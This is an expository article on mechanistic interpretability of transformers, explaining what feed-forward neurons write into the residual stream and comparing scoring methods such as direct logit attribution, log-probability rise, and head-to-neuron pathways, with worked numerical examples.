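# What feed-forward neurons write into a transformer's residual stream, and how a task's information pathways shape the effect

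## What does a feed-forward neuron write into the residual stream?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. A stack of layers updates these vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position. Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020).

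A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and on every input it adds some multiple of that vector to the residual stream at the current position. How this affects the model's answer is harder to say, because the same neuron, adding the same vector, can decide the answer in one task and make no difference in another.

In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) study models that take both images and text. They object that the usual rankings score each neuron in isolation and so miss how "task-dependent information pathways shape the write-in effects" of neurons. A pathway is a chain of components that carries information into a neuron or from the neuron to the answer. A write-in effect is the total change that a neuron's output makes to the answer through all pathways. Wang, Hu and Jiang's method, HONES, scores neurons using the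 attention heads that matter for a task.

A neuron can be irrelevant to a task because nothing in the task activates it. Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026) report a possible example in *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*. In a synthetic task that calls for different operations on different inputs, they found that separate groups of neurons served SUM and MAX. Disabling either group damaged its own operation and spared the other, a pattern called a double dissociation. A neuron can also be active in two tasks and add its direction to the residual stream in both, while only one of the tasks has later components that use the addition. An activation record alone is not enough to tell these two tasks apart.

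### The residual stream and the parts around it

The vector at each position has a name, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. At any depth the stream is therefore just a sum. With constant bias terms left out, the final vector at a position is

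$$r_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_j + \sum_{\text{neurons}} a_i v_i ,$$

where $e$ is the initial vector for the token (its embedding), $h_j$ is the output of attention head $j$, and $a_i v_i$ is what neuron $i$ adds. Once something is in the sum it stays there, unless a later component adds its negative.

This much is algebra, so it holds for any standard transformer. The same paper's analysis of trained models covers only models of at most two layers, with no feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues say they had much less success understanding the feed-forward part.

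They also point out that one feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension. Their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another, so a neuron that pushes the stream towards one feature will usually push it a little towards several others.

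An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own result to the stream. A head moves information from one position to another through two computations. The first determines where the head reads by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each available position and turning the matches into weights that sum to one. The second determines what the head copies by passing the stream at the source positions through two fixed matrices, then adds the weighted result at the destination. A neuron's addition can alter either computation. Because a feed-forward layer processes each position separately, anything a neuron adds at an earlier token can reach the last token only through a head.

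Before a layer, normalisation rescales a copy of the stream vector to a standard size. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, the feed-forward layer receives this copy, and its output is added to the unnormalised vector. Elhage and colleagues mostly ignore normalisation because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling factor. That factor still affects the size of an effect. An addition of a given length has less effect when the stream vector is already long, because the next normalisation shrinks the addition along with the rest of the vector.

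After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised final vector with that token's row of the matrix, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The row for the correct token is the answer direction, and the further the final vector extends along it, the higher that token's logit.

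Researchers in this field often use two interventions, ablation and patching. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, its mean, or its value on another input to see how the model's answer changes. Patching copies a component's activation from a chosen input into a run on a different input.

### One neuron, step by step

Take the normalised vector $x$ at one position. In a plain feed-forward layer a neuron has an input vector $k$ and an output vector $v$, each with as many dimensions as the stream. The neuron first takes the dot product $k \cdot x$, which is large when $x$ points in the direction of $k$. This is all that "reading a direction" means. A nonlinear function $f$ then turns the dot product into the neuron's activation. The simplest such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero; GELU and Swish are smoother versions of it. Finally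 the neuron adds its output vector, multiplied by the activation:

$$\text{write} = a\,v, \qquad a = f(k \cdot x).$$

A feed-forward neuron writes the product $a v$ into the residual stream, where $a$ is its activation and $v$ is its output vector, one row of the layer's second weight matrix (the down-projection). Training fixes $v$ and the neuron's input vector $k$, so only $a$ varies with the text. Wang and colleagues start from this product and take the activation at the last token of the input, because that position directly shapes the next prediction.

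Many models also have biases. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a version of the formula that includes them. One bias is added inside the nonlinearity and shifts the point at which a neuron becomes active. A second is added to the layer's output; it is the same on every input and belongs to no neuron. The rest of the layer's output is the sum of the individual neurons' writes, so no neuron's write depends on the activation of any other neuron in the layer. Neurons in the same layer interact only when a later component reads the sum.

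Recent models mostly use gated layers, which complicate the picture in one important respect. OLMo and Llama use a gated function known as SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a close relative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write it out for a single neuron. The neuron now has two reading vectors, a gate vector and a linear input vector, and it multiplies the two readings:

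$$\text{write} = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}} .$$

Only the gate reading passes through the nonlinearity. The other factor can be positive or negative, so the product can be too. A gated neuron can therefore add or subtract its output vector, depending on the input, whereas a plain ReLU neuron can only add it.

Swish is a second source of sign changes. For inputs slightly below zero, it returns a small negative number (never lower than about −0.28), which flips the sign of the product again. Together, the two sources give four cases.

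| Gate reading | Linear reading | Activation | What reaches the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, often large | the output vector |
| positive | negative | negative, often large | the output vector reversed |
| slightly negative | positive | negative, usually small | the output vector reversed |
| slightly negative | negative | positive, usually small | the output vector |

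The small values in the lower half of the table may still matter, as a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B suggests. In *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the model over about 20 million tokens of its training data and sorted each neuron's activations by the four sign combinations. The output vector of neuron 31.9634 lies close to the unembedding row for "again", and both reading vectors point roughly the opposite way. From the weights alone, they expected mostly positive activations. But the neuron often activates negatively, with a positive gate and a negative linear reading, where the next word is an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead", and this lowers the score of "again".

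When both readings are negative, the neuron does the opposite and pushes "again" up. Its largest activations in this case occur where "again" is the right next word or at least a plausible one, for instance on the token "once". These activations are much smaller than the others, so a tool that lists only a neuron's strongest activations would have missed them. There is no obvious pattern when both readings are positive (the top example falls on "door") or in the mixed case with a slightly negative gate.

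Reversing both the linear input vector and the output vector leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged, since the two minus signs cancel. The 2025 paper records the "again" neuron with both vectors reversed. Whether a gated neuron promotes the word its output vector points towards therefore depends on the sign of its activation.

### The key-value memory view

The idea of a neuron as something that writes content into the stream goes back to Geva and colleagues. They noticed that the formula for a feed-forward layer,

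$$\text{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V ,$$

almost matches that of an older device, the neural memory, which compares an input with a set of stored keys and returns a weighted mixture of the values attached to them. The rows of $K$ are the neurons' input vectors and the rows of $V$ their output vectors. (These keys have nothing to do with the key vectors of an attention head.) The one difference is that the neural memory uses a softmax, which forces the weights to sum to one, whereas a feed-forward layer lets each activation take whatever size it has.

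If the analogy is more than formal, keys should respond to recognisable patterns in the text, and values should favour the words that tend to follow those patterns. Geva and colleagues tested both predictions on a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text with 4,096 neurons in each layer. To test the keys, they sampled ten neurons per layer, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students to look for repeated patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower nine layers, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as fragments ending in the same word. In the upper layers, the fragments more often shared a topic. For example, one neuron in the top layer responded to passages about television shows.

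The results for the values were weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the model's output embedding matrix, took the top-ranked word, and checked whether it matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger fragment. The match rate was near zero in the first ten layers and rose from layer 11 onward, reaching 3.5%. That is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%, so upper-layer output vectors carry information about the next word. Even in those layers, though, the top-ranked word didn't match for more than 96% of neurons. The researchers suggest that lower layers may not work in the same vector space as the output, in which case we would learn little from projecting their vectors onto the vocabulary.

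Geva and colleagues' results on whole layers are more directly relevant to what a single neuron's write can do. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active, so hundreds wrote to the stream at once. In at least 68% of examples, the top word of the layer's combined output was not the top word of any of its neurons. Adding that output to the stream usually left the stream's top word unchanged. When the top word did change, it rarely changed to the layer's top word; more often it changed to a third word, as a sort of compromise. Geva and colleagues conjecture that feed-forward layers sometimes work by veto, lowering the score of the current top word so that another word overtakes it. If so, a neuron can determine the answer without promoting it.

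Wang and colleagues adopt this view and combine it with the account of attention as moving information. Attention heads select and route the information a task needs, and later feed-forward neurons write it into the residual stream. This division of labour is a working assumption of their method. It is consistent with the formulas but does not follow from them, since heads also add vectors to the stream.

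### What a neuron does to the direction it reads

Geva and colleagues examined keys and values mostly separately. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compare them directly by measuring the cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the directions it reads. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, and comparing the output vector with each of them gives six types of neuron.

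| Type | Output vector compared with the reading vectors | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | along the linear input, and along the gate vector | finds "review", adds more "review" |
| Conditional enrichment | along the linear input only | adds more "review" if the gate finds something else, say that a verb is due |
| Depletion | against the linear input, and in line with the gate vector | finds "review", subtracts it |
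| Conditional depletion | against the linear input only | subtracts "review" if the gate condition holds |
| Proportional change | in line with the gate vector only | finds "review", then adds or subtracts it in proportion to the linear reading |
| Orthogonal output | at right angles to both | writes a direction that it does not read |

They classified every feed-forward neuron in twelve models, counting a cosine as clearly different from zero when its absolute value exceeded 0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they present as representative, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 as many as half do. More than 80% of this quarter are conditional enrichment neurons, but the few in the late layers are more often of the depletion or proportional-change type. In all twelve models, the median cosine between linear input and output is positive in the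 early layers and negative at the end. Elhage and colleagues had earlier noticed neurons with strongly negative cosines and wondered whether they clear old information out of the stream. In GPT-2, which has ungated layers, such neurons sit mostly in the earlier layers, so the order found in gated models does not hold for all transformers.

The names describe these operations only roughly. An enrichment neuron almost never amplifies exactly what it read, because cosines near 1 are very rare. It adds something related, perhaps "Dublin" where it read "Ireland". In most neurons, the gate and linear input vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, but in several of the neurons examined individually, both seem to test for the same concept. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can each be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a cosine of about 0.7 with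 (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this arrangement double checking. A neuron with two such tests responds positively in a smaller region of the space than a neuron with one, so it can pick out a concept more precisely.

This analysis uses only the weights, so it takes little compute and can cover every neuron, but this also limits it. Gerstner and Schütze propose that enrichment neurons help with an early stage of factual recall, in which the model gathers attributes of the subject, and that depletion neurons remove information no longer needed for the prediction. They ran no ablations to test either idea. The six neurons they describe in detail are all from the last few layers and are ones they expected to be interpretable. Their example of a depletion neuron, the "again" neuron, strengthens "again" on just those inputs where the word fits. So a neuron's type does not determine the sign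 of its contribution on a given input, and we cannot tell from its weights alone whether any later head or neuron reads the direction it writes.

### Two neurons in three dimensions

In a small invented example, the residual stream has three dimensions and the answer direction is (1, 0, 0), so only the first coordinate of the final vector counts towards the correct token's score. Two neurons are active at the last position.

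| | Activation | Output vector | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | (0.5, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Neuron B | 6 | (0.2, 0, 1) | (1.2, 0, 6) |

Neuron B has three times the activation of neuron A, and its write is almost three times as long. Most of B's write lies in the third dimension and most of A's lies in the second, and the answer direction is zero in both. Those two coordinates can still change the answer if a later head or neuron reads them and, as a result, writes along the first dimension.

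## How is the direct effect of a neuron's write on the answer measured?

The direct effect of a write is the part of its write-in effect that reaches the output scores through the residual stream without passing through a later head or neuron. Only writes at the last position, where the model makes its prediction, have a direct effect.

Subtraction gives an exact definition. Take the final vector $r$, subtract the neuron's write $w$, and compare the answer token's logit before and after. With $N$ for the final normalisation and $u_t$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $t$, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, define the direct effect as

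$$\text{DE}_t(w) = u_t \cdot N(r) - u_t \cdot N(r - w).$$

All later heads and neurons keep their outputs from the original run. Any change the write would have caused in those outputs counts toward the indirect effect.

### Direct logit attribution

Most researchers use a simpler calculation, direct logit attribution, which treats the final normalisation as if it were linear. With the rest of the normalisation merged into the neighbouring weights, the logit is the dot product of $u_t$ with the final vector, divided by a single number $s$, the standard deviation of the vector's coordinates. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too (again leaving out constant terms):

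$$z_t = \frac{u_t \cdot r_{\text{final}}}{s} = \frac{1}{s}\Big( u_t \cdot e + \sum_{\text{heads}} u_t \cdot h_j + \sum_{\text{neurons}} a_i\, (u_t \cdot v_i) \Big).$$

Neuron $i$ therefore contributes $a_i (u_t \cdot v_i)/s$. One forward pass gives every activation, and one matrix multiplication per layer then scores all the neurons in that layer.

In the example of neurons A and B, let $s$ be 1. The answer direction is (1, 0, 0), so A's write of (1, 2, 0) contributes 1.0 to the answer's logit. B's write of (1.2, 0, 6) contributes 1.2, so direct logit attribution ranks B first.

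The method's weak point is that it treats $s$ as fixed, although $s$ is computed from the complete final vector, which includes the write. Suppose, for this calculation only, that the rest of the stream adds up to (2, 0, 0), and that the normalisation rescales every vector to a length of 7.6. The final vector is (4.2, 2, 6), which already has that length, so the answer's logit is 4.2. Without B's write, the vector is (3, 2, 0), which is less than half as long. The normalisation stretches it by a factor of 2.1, and the answer's logit rises to 6.3. Attribution gives B's write a contribution of +1.2, but removing the write raises the logit by 2.1. Removing A's write lowers the logit by 0.6, while attribution gives it a contribution of +1.0.

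One neuron in a real model will rarely supply so much of the final vector's length, but the error can still be large for bigger components. Baroni and colleagues computed the attribution and direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average direct effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model in which a constant replaced the division in every normalisation layer. The gap in that copy was zero, as expected from the algebra.

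That figure is for heads and may not hold for neurons. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares projections onto the vocabulary with direct effects measured by patching for the top three neurons in one feed-forward layer. The results are essentially the same apart from their magnitude. This suggests that projections are enough to identify which tokens a neuron promotes, although three neurons are a very small sample.

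By design, the method misses the effect of neurons that work mainly through $s$. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes last-layer neurons, in GPT-2 models and LLaMA2 7B, that write mostly along directions the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so their writes barely favour one token over another. But a longer final vector means a larger $s$, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident without changing its top choice. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their means, the model's predictions got worse. The same replacement made no difference in the copy without normalisation.

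Under the subtraction formula, this is a direct effect because no later head or neuron is involved, but the 2024 paper treats the part that passes through the normalisation as separate.

In HONES, Wang and colleagues simplify this further by leaving out $s$. They take the dot product of the write with the token's unembedding vector and call this direct vocabulary projection. For a single input, it ranks neurons in the same order as direct logit attribution, because $s$ is the same for every neuron. Averages over many inputs can differ, because inputs with a long final vector get more weight when $s$ is left out.

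### The rise in log-probability

A higher logit doesn't always make a token more likely. If a write adds 5 to the logit of every token, all the probabilities stay where they were, as Yu (2023) shows with a three-token vocabulary. One remedy is to subtract the contribution to a rival token's logit from the contribution to the answer's. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, take all the rivals into account at once. They score a neuron by how much its write raises the log-probability of the answer:

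$$\text{score}(w) = \log p(t \mid x + w) - \log p(t \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the stream at the neuron's own layer, just before the feed-forward output joins it. To get a probability from $x$, they multiply it by the unembedding matrix and apply a softmax, as if the model ended at that layer. Writing out the softmax gives

$$\text{score}(w) = u_t \cdot w \; - \; \log \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, e^{\,u_k \cdot w},$$

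where $k$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The first term is the direct vocabulary projection. The second is a kind of average of what the write does to all tokens, weighted by how likely each one already is, so pushing up a strong rival costs a neuron more than pushing up a token that had no chance.

The same write can therefore get very different scores. For example, suppose there are three tokens, the third is the answer, and a write adds 2 to the answer's logit and nothing to the others. If the stream gives logits of 1, 2 and 3, the answer starts at a probability of 67% and the write scores 0.34. If the logits are 3, 2 and 1, the answer starts at 9% and the same write scores 1.55. Yu also gives a pair of writes that both add 5 to the answer's logit and differ only in which of the other two tokens they favor. Starting from logits of 1, 2 and 3, the write that favors the second token takes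 the answer to 88%, and the one that favors the first takes it to 95%.

The score is meant to depend on what is already in the residual stream. Yu and Ananiadou object that scores based on the write alone overlook how its importance varies with those contents. Each score therefore applies to a neuron only for one input and at one depth. A neuron that repeats what earlier layers have already written will score low even if its output vector points directly toward the answer.

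The logarithm helps capture early writes, which the plain rise in probability would mostly miss even though it also takes the stream into account. Probability follows an S-shaped curve as the answer's logit grows, so it barely changes while the answer is still unlikely. The logarithm is closer to a straight line over that range. Yu and Ananiadou went from the initial vector to the final one in Llama-7B in 60 equal steps and measured the answer's probability at each. The log-probability rose almost linearly over the first 40 steps, while the probability rose almost linearly over the last 20. As a result, the neurons selected by the plain rise in probability were all in layer 23 or above, while those selected by the log version included some from layer 17 onwards. In their masking test, the log version did better than seven other simple scores, including one close to direct logit attribution.

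Because the score uses intermediate streams, it may be unreliable in lower layers. Geva and colleagues suspected that these layers do not share the output's vector space. If they are right, the probabilities computed from an early $x$ mean little, and so does any rise in them.

Researchers have since extended the score to mixture-of-experts models. In these, each feed-forward layer consists of many separate networks, called experts, and a gating network picks a few of them for each token and gives each a weight. A neuron's write then has one more factor:

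$$\text{write} = g\,a\,v,$$

where $g$ is the weight of the neuron's expert. If the gating network doesn't pick that expert, its neurons write nothing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, put this write into the log-probability formula and call the result Gated-LPI.

They used it to follow two open models, OLMoE-1B-7B and OLMo-7B, through training. OLMoE picks 8 of 64 experts in each layer, while OLMo has ordinary feed-forward layers. They tested both models on 906 pairs such as "Paris" and "France", and at each checkpoint they listed the 1% of feed-forward neurons with the largest scores. They then measured the overlap between one checkpoint's list and the next, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Between 100,000 and 600,000 training steps, this overlap averaged 25% in OLMoE and 6% in OLMo.

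Wang, Li and colleagues take this as a sign that sparse models develop a stable core of neurons early in training. But the two models also differ in depth and training data, and the researchers acknowledge the data as a possible confound. The score also depends on the rest of the stream, so a neuron can drop off the list between checkpoints even if its own write stays the same.

### Answers of more than one token

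So far the answer has been one token with one unembedding vector. Many answers are longer, and HONES has to compare tasks whose outputs range from a short phrase to a full image caption. Wang and colleagues therefore build a single target vector for the whole answer. For tasks with a fixed set of possible outputs, they add up the unembedding vectors of the answer's tokens and rescale the sum to length 1:

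$$u_y = \frac{\sum_{k \in y} u_k}{\big\lVert \sum_{k \in y} u_k \big\rVert}.$$

A neuron's score is the dot product of its write with $u_y$.

Suppose the answer is "traffic light" and the residual stream has two dimensions, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "traffic" and (0, 1) for "light". Their sum is (1, 1), and scaling it to length 1 gives a target vector of about (0.71, 0.71). A write of (2, 0), which promotes only "traffic", scores about 1.4, the same as a write of (0, 2), which promotes only "light".

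Those two writes have opposite effects. At the last input token, where HONES reads the activations, the model is about to produce "traffic". A neuron that promotes "light" there makes the correct first token less likely, yet it receives the full score. The sum doesn't depend on token order, so "light traffic" has the same target vector as "traffic light". Averaging can also hide a strong effect, since a write of (−2, 2) shifts the balance sharply from "traffic" to "light" but scores zero.

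Most tokens in a caption are words like "a" and "on" that carry little information about the picture. For open-ended text, Wang and colleagues therefore weight each token by its inverse document frequency, which is high for tokens found in few examples and low for tokens found in most. If "dog" has a weight of 1 and "surfboard" a weight of 3, and their unembedding vectors are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), the target vector is about (0.32, 0.95). A write that promotes "surfboard" then scores three times as much as an equal write that promotes "dog". This weighting keeps common words from dominating the target, but it also gives large weights to rare words that may be incidental to the image. A differently worded caption of the same picture would also give a different target vector.

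One could instead feed the model the correct answer token by token and score each neuron at every step against the next correct token. This would preserve the order of the tokens but require recording many more activations for a long caption. The single target vector lets HONES score all its tasks with the same formula from one position.

### Scores that do not use the answer

Two recent methods avoid the choice of a target vector by leaving the answer out of the score. The simpler of them uses the length of the write, which is the size of the activation times the length of the output vector:

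$$\lVert w \rVert = |a|\,\lVert v \rVert .$$

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, use the length of each neuron's write to look for neurons connected with three kinds of mistake: calling a tool when none applies, failing to call one that is needed, and calling the right tool with wrong arguments. No single token represents such a mistake, so there is no obvious answer direction to project the write onto. They average each neuron's write length separately over failed and correct runs, then pool the top 3% of neurons from both lists.

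With $s$ fixed, a write's direct contribution to a logit is at most its length times the length of the unembedding vector, divided by $s$, so a very short write can't contribute much. A long write can still contribute nothing if it is at right angles to the answer direction. Length also doesn't depend on the sign of the activation. Ke and colleagues restore the sign when they train a detector on the selected neurons. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the detector's score for wrong arguments from 0.854 to 0.891, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

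The detector works well, but its performance is poor evidence for choosing neurons by length. Ke and colleagues report that random sets of neurons, matched for size and spread over the layers, did almost as well, differing by at most 0.011.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, measure how far a write agrees with what its layer adds as a whole. Let $\Delta r$ be the sum of all the writes in the layer at one position. The score of a write is its length along the direction of that sum:

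$$\text{alignment}(w) = w \cdot \frac{\Delta r}{\lVert \Delta r \rVert}.$$

These scores sum over the layer to exactly the length of $\Delta r$, so each is a neuron's share of the update. A neuron that writes against the update has a negative share. When writes partly cancel, the part that cancels doesn't count toward their scores. For instance, if two neurons write (1, 3) and (1, −3), the layer's update is (2, 0) and each neuron scores 1, although each write is more than 3 long.

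RACE is meant to find neurons that contribute consistently across a domain, such as code. It records the alignment at every token the model generates, about 99,000 positions for one set of programming problems. It then scores each neuron by its mean alignment minus a margin for uncertainty. The margin is larger when the values vary more and smaller when there are more observations, so a neuron with a few very high values can rank below one with moderate but regular values. Selecting neurons from the first generated token alone gave much weaker results in a masking test.

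Wang, Liu and colleagues considered measuring a neuron's write along the answer direction but rejected the idea. They argue that a neuron in a middle layer may write information that later layers have yet to turn into a word, so projecting its write onto the vocabulary would undervalue it. They also argue that the projection favours late layers, whose writes are already close to the output. Their own scores were also highest in late layers, so they rank neurons within each layer and take the same number from each.

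Measuring a neuron against the layer's update also has a drawback. Geva and colleagues' results on whole layers suggest that much of what a layer adds may do little to change the answer, so a neuron can supply a large share of the update and still contribute very little to the prediction.

The table below gives the scores for neurons A and B. For the log-probability row, we assume that the answer starts at 50% probability and that neither write changes any other token's logit. For the last row, we assume that A and B are the only active neurons in one layer.

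| Score | A | B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 1.0 | 1.2 | How much of the answer's logit comes from this write? |
| Rise in log-probability | 0.38 | 0.43 | How much more likely does the write make the answer, given what is already in the stream? |
| Length of the write | 2.2 | 6.1 | How much does the neuron add to the stream, in any direction? |
| Alignment with the layer's update | 0.9 | 5.8 | How much of the layer's combined update comes from this neuron? |

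B ranks first on all four scores, narrowly on the two that use the answer and by a wide margin on the other two. The 2 in A's second coordinate raises its length and alignment scores somewhat, but none of the four scores depends on whether a later head or neuron reads that coordinate.

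## By which pathways does a write reach the answer, and how does the task change them?

The layers after a neuron all work on a stream that contains its write. If the write disappears, their outputs may change too, and the write-in effect includes these changes. Let $z_t$ be the answer's logit in the normal run, and $z_t^{(-w)}$ its logit in a run where the write is missing and every later head and neuron recomputes its output. The write-in effect, or total effect, is

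$$\text{TE}_t(w) = z_t - z_t^{(-w)} = \text{DE}_t(w) + \text{IE}_t(w).$$

The direct effect comes from the earlier subtraction formula, which freezes all later outputs. The indirect effect is defined as the rest of the total effect. The two can have opposite signs. For example, a write may raise the answer's logit directly and also cause a later head to lower it.

### The routes out of a neuron

A write to the residual stream can affect the output scores directly or through later neurons and attention heads. It can enter a head through any of the head's query, key and value computations.

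| Where the write goes | What it changes | Position affected |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | the score of each token | the last position only |
| Later neuron | that neuron's activation | the same position |
| Later head, as value | what the head copies from this position | this position and later ones |
| Later head, as key | how much attention this position attracts | this position and later ones |
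| Later head, as query | where the head looks from this position | the same position |

Ignoring normalisation, a write $w$ adds $k' \cdot w$ to the reading of a later neuron with input vector $k'$. If the two vectors are at right angles, the reading doesn't change. Otherwise, the later neuron adds more or less of its own output vector, which may point in a direction in which $w$ has no component.

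For a head, the output at one position is a weighted sum over the positions available to it:

$$h = \sum_s \alpha_s M r_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_s}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j}},$$

where $r_s$ is the (normalised) stream at position $s$, $k_s$ is the key from that position, $q$ is the query and $M$ is the head's fixed copying matrix. A write at position $s$ becomes part of $r_s$, so the head copies $\alpha_s M w$ to the destination. The same write can also alter $k_s$, and with it the weight $\alpha_s$. A write at the destination alters $q$ and can shift all the weights at once.

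Feed-forward layers never combine positions, so a write at the second token of a ten-token prompt must pass through at least one attention head to affect the prediction. If the write occurs at that token in the last feed-forward layer, it has no effect, because no head follows. A write at the last position in the same layer affects the prediction only directly.

Some neurons may act mainly by changing where a head attends. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that appear to switch heads on and off. Heads often place all their attention on the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text. If the vector a head copies from that token is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the stream.

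Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to the first token and 80% to the rest. A write that raises the first token's attention score by about 3.6 changes the split to 90% and 10%. The other tokens keep their relative weights, but their joint contribution shrinks to an eighth of what it was. A neuron that makes such a write can change the effect of other neurons' writes even if its own output vector is unrelated to the answer. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and illustrate it with a handful of neurons.

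Attention to the first token is very common. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a figure that puts it at almost 80% of all attention in Llama-3 405B, and notes that researchers usually interpret such attention as a resting state. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating heads that attended heavily to the first token consistently had little effect, which fits that interpretation.

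But such heads may have a combined effect. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examines how GPT-2 small completes prompts about capital cities. In the last layer, most heads attend to the first token, and some of them copy frequent words such as "the" and "and" from it. Blocking heads one at a time did not stop the layer from suppressing the correct city. When the researchers forced these heads to attend only to the last position, the city's probability, decoded just before the final feed-forward layer, rose from 13% to 32%.

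### Three ways a task changes the effect

For a small write at the last position, and with the normalisation factor $s$ held fixed, the total effect is approximately

$$\text{TE}_t \approx \frac{a}{s}\; u_t \cdot (v + P v).$$

The matrix $P$ represents all the later heads and neurons together, and converts an addition to the stream at the neuron's position into the change these components make to the final vector. The first $v$ is the direct effect and $Pv$ is the indirect effect. A write at an earlier position has no direct effect, so only $Pv$ remains.

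Training fixes the output vector $v$. Apart from the scaling by $s$, a task can change the effect in three ways:

- Upstream, different information reaches the neuron, which changes its activation $a$.
- Downstream, different heads and neurons read the write, which changes $P$. Attention weights depend on the input, so $P$ does too.
- A different token counts as the answer, which changes $u_t$.

Neuron A again writes (1, 2, 0), and $s$ is again 1. Suppose that a later head takes half of the second coordinate at the position it attends to and adds it along the answer direction (1, 0, 0). When the task makes the head attend only to A's position, the head adds 1.0 to A's direct effect of 1.0 on the answer's logit, so A's total effect is 2.0. When the head attends elsewhere, A's total effect is 1.0. If the head gives A's position 30% of its attention, the total is 1.3.

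| Change from the starting case | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: activation 2, head attends here, answer direction (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Upstream: activation falls to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Downstream: head attends elsewhere | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Answer: answer direction becomes (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An upstream change scales down the write, so the direct and indirect effects shrink by the same factor in this example and by roughly the same factor in a real model. A downstream change leaves the write and the direct effect unchanged. Only the upstream change would show up in a record of A's activation.

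Wang and colleagues describe attention heads as routing information to neurons upstream. They also warn that attention may filter out what a highly active neuron writes downstream. The order of the layers determines which of these roles an experiment on a head can test. Disturbing a head can change the activations of neurons that come after it. Neurons in earlier layers have already written to the stream, so the head can only read what they wrote.

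### Heads that feed neurons

The simplest measure of an upstream pathway is the dot product of a head's output and a neuron's input vector. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses this as the score for each head and neuron, and the score is zero if the head is in a later layer than the neuron. The paper defines a head as active for a neuron on a given prompt when its score is more than two standard deviations above the average.

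This is the input-side counterpart of direct logit attribution. A neuron's reading is $k \cdot x$. Because $x$ is a sum, the reading splits into one share for each earlier head and neuron, again apart from normalisation. The score covers only the direct step from head to neuron. If a head activates one neuron and that neuron's write activates another, the score attributes this contribution to the first neuron, not the head.

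The 2024 work on factual recall is an early account of attention heads supplying information to later layers. It uses 225 prompts, made by combining 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", with 15 countries. The country's name appears mid-prompt, and the model has to produce the capital at the end.

Two heads in GPT-2 small, head 8 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10, attend mostly to the country and carry its name to the last position. The more either head attended to the country, the further its output pointed along the country's unembedding row. The correlation was 0.77 for the layer 9 head and 0.90 for the layer 10 head.

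The feed-forward layers at the last position then act on this information. The researchers approximated each feed-forward layer's output as a weighted sum of the head outputs in its layer, the incoming residual stream and a constant vector. In layer 9, the head that carries the country received the largest positive weight, so the feed-forward layer appears to amplify that head's output. In layer 10, the country is still more likely than the capital just before the feed-forward layer, but less likely just after it.

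The researchers propose that layer 10 turns the residual stream from the country towards the capital. In the plane of the two unembedding rows, the layer's output has a cosine of only 0.36 with the direction from country to capital. The constant vector from the approximation has a cosine of 0.95 with that direction, which fits the proposal better but is a less direct measurement.

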